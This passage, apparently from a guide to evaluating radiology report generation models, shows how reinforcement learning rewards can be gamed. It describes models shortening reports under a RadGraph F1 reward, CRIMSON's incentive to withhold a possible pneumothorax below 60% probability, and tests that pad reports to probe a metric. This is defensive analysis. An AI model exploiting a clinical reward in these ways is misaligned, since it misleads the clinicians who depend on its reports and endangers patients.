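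A reward can also make reports too short. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several rewards for RadVLM, another chest X-ray model.

| Reward | Characters per report | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 |
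| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 |

Training on RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and badly lowered the other clinical scores. It even raised RadGraph F1 less than training on the other rewards did.

Combining metrics makes it harder for a model to exploit a flaw in any one of them. The Microsoft model in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* was trained with a reward that included BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a language model's count of clinical errors. The number of errors fell steadily during training when the reward included the error count, but fluctuated when it didn't. Since that comparison measures errors with the same count used in the reward, a review by four radiologists is stronger evidence. They rated the finished model above three others and found the fewest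 errors in its reports.

An easier check is to keep one metric out of training. *CARE-X* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that was trained without CRIMSON as a reward and then scored higher on CRIMSON than three competing models on all four test sets. The paper concludes that its reinforcement learning brought genuine clinical improvement. But CRIMSON appeared too late for the researchers to score the model from before reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from other differences between the models.

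CRIMSON's formula would create its own incentives if developers trained on it. Suppose a patient is normal apart from a possible pneumothorax, which is present with probability $p$. Reporting it earns 1 if it is there and −0.5 if it isn't. Leaving it out earns 0 if it is there and 1 if it isn't. Reporting therefore pays only if

$$p - 0.5(1 - p) > 1 - p$$

which means $p > 0.6$. Most doctors would want to hear about a possible pneumothorax at a far lower probability. For a finding that isn't actionable, the threshold is about 0.55, so the model would need to be more confident to report the more dangerous finding. The calculation leaves out hedged statements such as "possible pneumothorax", which CRIMSON might credit in part. A model trained this way would also have no reason to keep writing negatives, including the ones that answer the doctor's question.

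### Retesting the repaired metric

A repaired metric needs new test pairs, because the developer has already used the old ones to find the fault and adjust the rule. The new pairs should come from different reports and, if possible, from clinicians who had no part in designing the repair.

The retest should cover every aspect, since a repair for one can make scoring worse on another. The simplest comparison is to count how many matched pairs the repair fixed and how many it broke for each aspect. If it fixed 14 of 60 location pairs and broke 4, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The same count for negation might show that the repair broke more pairs than it fixed.

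The tests for each aspect should also cover errors in both directions. A metric trained to penalize missed findings should still penalize invented ones, and one made more sensitive to location should still accept "basal" for "basilar". To test CRIMSON's blind spot, the harmful edit could remove "no pneumothorax" from the report on an X-ray taken after placing a catheter, and the harmless edit could remove "the ribs are intact". CRIMSON would give both versions the same score.

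If the metric will serve as a reward, the developer should also try to game it before training. Corbière and colleagues tried this with RadMatch on each ReXVal candidate. The error count rose by 0.02 when they repeated the candidate, by 0.08 when they added five generic normal statements, and by 2.33 when they added three hedged abnormal ones, so padding a report didn't improve its result. After training, the developer should compare the length of the model's reports with that of the radiologists' reports and have clinicians read a sample, because the model may learn a way to game the metric that nobody tested.
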